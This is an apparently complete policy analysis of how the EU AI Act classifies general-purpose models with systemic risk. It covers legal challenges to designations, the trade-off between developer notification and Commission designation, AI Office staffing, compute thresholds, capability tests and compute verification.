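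The part about guidance could carry over to the EU, because EU judges also expect an authority to follow its published rules or explain why it has not. The part about costs probably could not. Meta argued that counting Messenger as a separate service would discourage companies from developing new features, and the General Court replied that innovation is not a criterion for designation. Annex XIII doesn't mention costs or innovation either.

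### An imagined challenge

Suppose the Commission tests the distilled model in June 2027 with unpublished questions. The model scores 81 and the leading models score 84. In October, two developers release new models that score 93. In November, the Commission relies on the June results to designate the distilled model, concluding that its capabilities are equivalent "in view of the criteria in Annex XIII".

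The provider should first challenge the date of the comparison. On the day of the decision its model was 12 points behind, and the Marketplace ruling requires the Commission to consider the facts as they stood that day. The Commission could answer that it can't repeat its tests every time someone releases a model. That would justify not running a full new evaluation, but it wouldn't justify ignoring widely reported results. If the decision did not mention the October releases, the provider would probably win on this point.

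It would also have a strong complaint about the decision's reasons, which do not explain how much weight each criterion had or why a gap of 3 points was small enough. The Commission could explain its thinking in detail to the judges, but they would disregard anything that was not already in the decision or clear from its context.

The provider would have a weaker case if it challenged the test itself, for example by claiming that some of the official answers were wrong or that the questions favoured models trained on certain data. The judges would look for a manifest error, which would be hard to find in an evaluation that qualified outside experts ran with new questions. The provider would have more success if the Commission had relied only on public benchmarks. According to PPC Land, the judges in Opera's case held that the Commission must investigate diligently and consider relevant material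 that it has or could reasonably have obtained.

No court has decided whether a provider challenging a designation under Annex XIII can bring new evidence to court. Meta could not, but the rule applied to Meta covers companies that have to rebut a presumption. The provider of the distilled model faces no presumption, so it could argue for the more generous rule in competition law, which lets a company present evidence for the first time before the General Court. Because the question is open, a careful provider would give the Commission all its evidence before the Commission decides.

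If a provider complained that it had not been properly heard, the outcome would depend on what the Commission had disclosed to it. The judges in Meta's case confirmed the right to be heard before a designation, but they accepted that the Commission could add new sources in its final decision, because Meta had been able to comment on the main points. A provider that had received its scores and a description of the test would probably lose, but one that had received only the conclusion could win by showing that it might have defended itself better with more information.

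The provider might also object that the Commission had not designated a similar model from another developer. This argument rarely succeeds because the Commission has to assess each case individually. Meta made the same argument and lost because it had not shown that its situation was comparable to Apple's or Microsoft's. An AI provider would need its rival's confidential test results to show that their models were comparable.

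The hardest thing to predict is how a court would interpret "equivalent". If the judges treat it as a legal term, they will define it themselves and might require a model to be nearly as good as the best. If they treat it as a technical judgment, they will probably accept any reasonable gap that the Commission explains. The provider would argue for the first approach because the word determines who has legal duties under the Act. The Commission would reply that nobody can say whether a 3-point gap matters without understanding the test. A court could well combine the two approaches, deciding which models the Commission must use for the comparison but letting the Commission set the size of the gap.

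On these facts the court would probably annul the designation, because the Commission ignored the October releases and gave too little explanation for its decision. The court might have upheld a better-written decision, especially if the Commission had shown that the model was still among the best at something dangerous, such as hacking. The Commission could try to designate the model again after the judgment, but it would then have to compare it with the leading models of 2030.

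## Should the developer or the regulator make the decision?

Above the compute threshold, it makes sense for the developer to decide first, because it knows how much compute it used and the AI Office has too few people to examine every large model. Below the threshold, the regulator is better placed to decide, because classification depends on how a model compares with its rivals, and no developer can see all of the rival models' test results. The AI Act divides the work roughly this way. Its weak point is checking developers' decisions, since some have reasons to leave their own models out and the AI Office may not notice.

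### Who has the information?

A developer knows how many chips it used, how long they ran and what data it used. Outsiders have to guess much of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 33 models that it estimates to be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It has found another 22 that are probably below the threshold but could be above it.

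When a developer has published too little, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would make the same mistake with other models near the threshold.

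The best argument for letting the regulator decide is that it can compare models. A developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models or confidential test results, but the Commission can ask for both. This matters most for models below the compute threshold, because above it the developer needs only its own compute figure.

A defender of self-notification could reply that the Commission gets most of its information from developers anyway. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls the power to demand documents the foundation of the Act's enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how a company trained its model. So the regulator needs the developer's records even when it makes the decision itself.

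### How fast does a decision come?

Notification is much faster. The developer has two weeks, and that period can start before training does. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. That would give the duty a clearer starting date, though the paper also calls for rules on how certain a company must be that it will pass the threshold.

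A designation takes longer because the Commission has to gather evidence, hear the provider and write a reasoned decision. If the case depends on the model's capabilities, someone also has to test them.

Designation has the advantage of settling the matter, whereas a rebuttal can stay undecided indefinitely. That delay costs the provider money but doesn't leave the public unprotected, because the extra duties still apply. If a developer wrongly fails to notify, however, there is no notification to act on, and everyone has to wait for the slower process of designation.

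### How many models are there?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They started from about 30 models in April 2025. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, estimated how much of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

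The forecast differs from the number of models the AI Act will cover. It counts models that developers may never offer in the EU and omits companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model. The underlying database also covers only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive.

The forecast is difficult to check against what has happened since. Epoch's count of 33 models looks close to the starting figure, but Kumar and Manning took that figure from Epoch, so the match confirms little. The newest models on Epoch's list date from mid-2025, so 33 is almost certainly too low by now. The list omits GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for example, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives as examples of general-purpose models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.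 That fits the rapid growth Kumar and Manning expected, but there doesn't seem to be a full public count for late 2026.

### Can the AI Office keep up?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit slightly lower, at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

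The European Commission hopes to fill about 40 more posts in its AI Office in 2027. According to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on the budget, are open only to EU citizens and start with a one-year contract. They are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, so the number of people who can test a model will grow by fewer than 40.

These numbers are too small for the regulator to decide every case. Suppose that a careful decision takes three people eight months, the time the Commission needed for iPadOS. That is two person-years per model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year on average up to the end of 2028:

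Regulator decides on every model: 37 × 2 = 74 person-years a year

Developers notify, and one in ten submits a rebuttal: about 4 × 2 = 8 person-years a year

The first figure is more than the combined staff of both units, who also have other work. Under this summer's amendments, the AI Office supervises many AI systems as well as models, including systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The staffing assumption is mine, because nobody has published a real figure. Decisions should get faster with practice, but even if they took half the effort, the regulator would have little time left for enforcement.

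Others have called for a much larger office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

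etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the news site Heise, reports that the Commission is still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these are ready, the Commission depends more on outside evaluators and on access that the developers provide.

### Who has to prove what?

Under notification with a rebuttal, the developer must show that its model is safe to leave out of the systemic-risk class, whereas under designation by the Annex XIII criteria, the regulator must show that the model belongs in it. The burden of proof matters most for a model that nobody understands well, which stays in the class if the developer has the burden and out of it if the regulator does.

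Some researchers, including Akash Wasil and colleagues in a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety", want developers to have to prove that advanced AI is safe, as aircraft manufacturers must do for new planes. Supporters of this approach should prefer notification. The developer can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else, and it has a reason to do so if its model will otherwise be classified. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer is better off not looking for evidence of danger.

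A rebuttal is much less demanding than the approach Wasil and colleagues propose. A company that can't prove its plane is safe may not sell it, but a provider whose rebuttal fails may still sell its model if it meets the extra duties.

Critics of this burden worry that the compute threshold covers too many models, since some of them are well behind the leaders. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" for departing from the technology-neutral approach the Act takes to AI systems. Compliance also adds proportionally much more to the cost of a small training run than to that of a large one.

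Much of this disagreement depends on how often a doubtful model is dangerous. Suppose compliance costs €5 million per model, and the extra duties would prevent €500 million of harm when a model is dangerous. If 1 in 50 doubtful models is dangerous, applying the duties to a doubtful model prevents €10 million of harm on average, twice the cost of compliance. If only 1 in 500 is dangerous, it prevents €1 million, a fifth of the cost. Nobody knows the real figures. People who fear catastrophes would put the harm far above €500 million, while critics think the danger from models in the middle of the field is close to zero.

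The two procedures also tend to produce different errors. Self-classification tends to leave out models whose developers would rather not be covered, as the cases of New York's employers and the adult sites near the EU's user threshold suggest. A regulator will mostly miss models it had no time to examine. It is less likely to include a model wrongly, because it must give reasons and may have to defend them in court.

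I would keep the burden on developers above the threshold, because they should be doing most of this testing anyway, but make it cheaper to meet. The Commission could name the benchmarks it accepts, say how far behind the leading models a model must be to leave the class, and promise an answer within 45 working days, the period for designations under the Digital Markets Act. A small company with a mediocre model could then leave the class before paying for full compliance.

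### Who can be held to account?

A regulator has to answer for its decisions in public. Virkkunen gave Parliament the staff numbers because Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. A designated provider can also demand reasons and go to court. A developer that quietly decides its model is outside the class doesn't have to explain the decision unless the Commission asks.

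The best argument for making the developer decide is that it risks a fine if it gets the classification wrong, whereas nobody fines the Commission for overlooking a model. If classification were entirely the regulator's job, a developer could defend itself after an accident by saying that nobody had told it its model was covered.

Another concern with designation is political pressure. Hacker and colleagues summarise earlier criticism that the vague criteria could lead to uneven and politically influenced designations, and cite Palumbo, who asks how much political discretion the law gives and to whom. This is a reasonable worry, since the Commission also negotiates trade with the countries where most of the leading developers are based and wants European AI companies to succeed. A fixed compute threshold is crude, but it is the same for every company, whatever its home country.

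### Raising the threshold

France, Germany and some of the experts who helped draft the code of practice have asked for a higher threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to set it at 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would free many mid-range models from the extra duties and save the AI Office work, but the effect would be smaller than the size of the increase suggests. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, about half the number above 10^25. The relief also wouldn't last. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

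A threshold tied to the largest training run would be more stable. If it covered every model whose training run was at least a tenth as large, Kumar and Manning expect it to add a median of 14 to 16 models a year. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which is often secret, and a company's status could depend on what a competitor did. The Commission could solve this by publishing a new figure each year, if it could adopt delegated acts that quickly.

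Any higher threshold has the same drawback. The presumption would no longer cover a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to justify designating such models one by one, and it doesn't have the staff to do that.

### Adding capability tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose classifying models by a combined benchmark score. This would fix the main weakness of classifying by compute, because it could include a small distilled model and exclude a large mediocre one. The AI Office seems to be preparing for something similar, since its job advertisement mentions developing benchmarks for capabilities, reach and systemic risks.

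Capability tests give the regulator less warning than a compute figure because a developer can't run a benchmark on a model it hasn't trained. They also give developers a reason to make their models look weak, and they may require hundreds of small companies to pay for testing just to learn that the rules don't cover them. A cheap first test would help with the cost. I would use capability tests alongside the compute threshold, so that compute gives the early warning and the tests correct it later.

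Adding the number of users as a criterion would go further. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* points out that this could bring more providers under the rules and would require regulators to learn how to monitor problems such as bias and misinformation. An understaffed office should probably not start with this change.

### Covering companies instead of models

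Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the law should regulate the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. They suggested spending on AI research as a possible trigger for regulation. The American state laws partly take this approach by adding a revenue test.

Applying the rules to companies based on their spending would prevent most of the accounting tricks, such as splitting a training run, distilling the company's own model or keeping a model in-house. Accountants already check what companies spend. This approach also suits the duties, because a company uses much the same security team to protect all its model weights.

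A test based on a company's spending would miss a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek built V3, a capable model, with a modest training run, and the next company to do this might spend too little to be covered. The test could also burden a large company whose models are harmless. The EU would need new legislation to introduce it, because the AI Act's duties apply to providers of particular models and a delegated act could not change that. The test looks useful as an addition to the present rules, but as a replacement it would leave out some of the models that designation is meant to cover.

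### Checking compute independently

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that existing compute rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a broader complaint by the legal scholar Ebers that providers largely certify themselves under the AI Act, without independent technical scrutiny. In their open letter, The Future Society and other groups ask for the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute.

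One way is to ask whoever owns the computers. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on cloud companies that hosted very large clusters, those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast connections between the chips. Such a cluster could reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours at full speed:

10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds

A report like this shows that a customer could have trained a large model, but not whether it did. An auditor with access to the training logs could find out. Hardware that records its own use might eventually provide this evidence automatically, but that would require new chips or software and the cooperation of companies outside Europe.

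Verification fixes the biggest weakness of self-notification, which is that a developer can report a false figure or none. But it puts trade secrets at risk, because the logs reveal how a company trains its models. It also doesn't help with a dangerous model that really is below the threshold. I think auditing the provider's calculation would be worthwhile for models near 10^25 FLOP, and it would take far fewer people than a full evaluation.

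### Letting an outside body classify

An outside body could protect classification from both the developer's interests and the Commission's politics. Few people have worked out how this would work for systemic-risk models. In the closest well-known proposal, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested in 2023 that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Such firms could pay better than the Commission and hire people from outside the EU.

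Outside classifiers would depend on the companies they judge. If a developer can choose its classifier, it will prefer a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could assign the classifier instead, but there are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for the leading developers.

EU law is a further obstacle, because since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how far the Commission can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. Deciding whether a model is "equivalent" to the leading ones involves a lot of discretion. A more modest change would let the scientific panel publish its opinion on a doubtful model and require the Commission to explain any disagreement. The Commission would still be answerable in court, and it would find it harder to ignore a model for political reasons.
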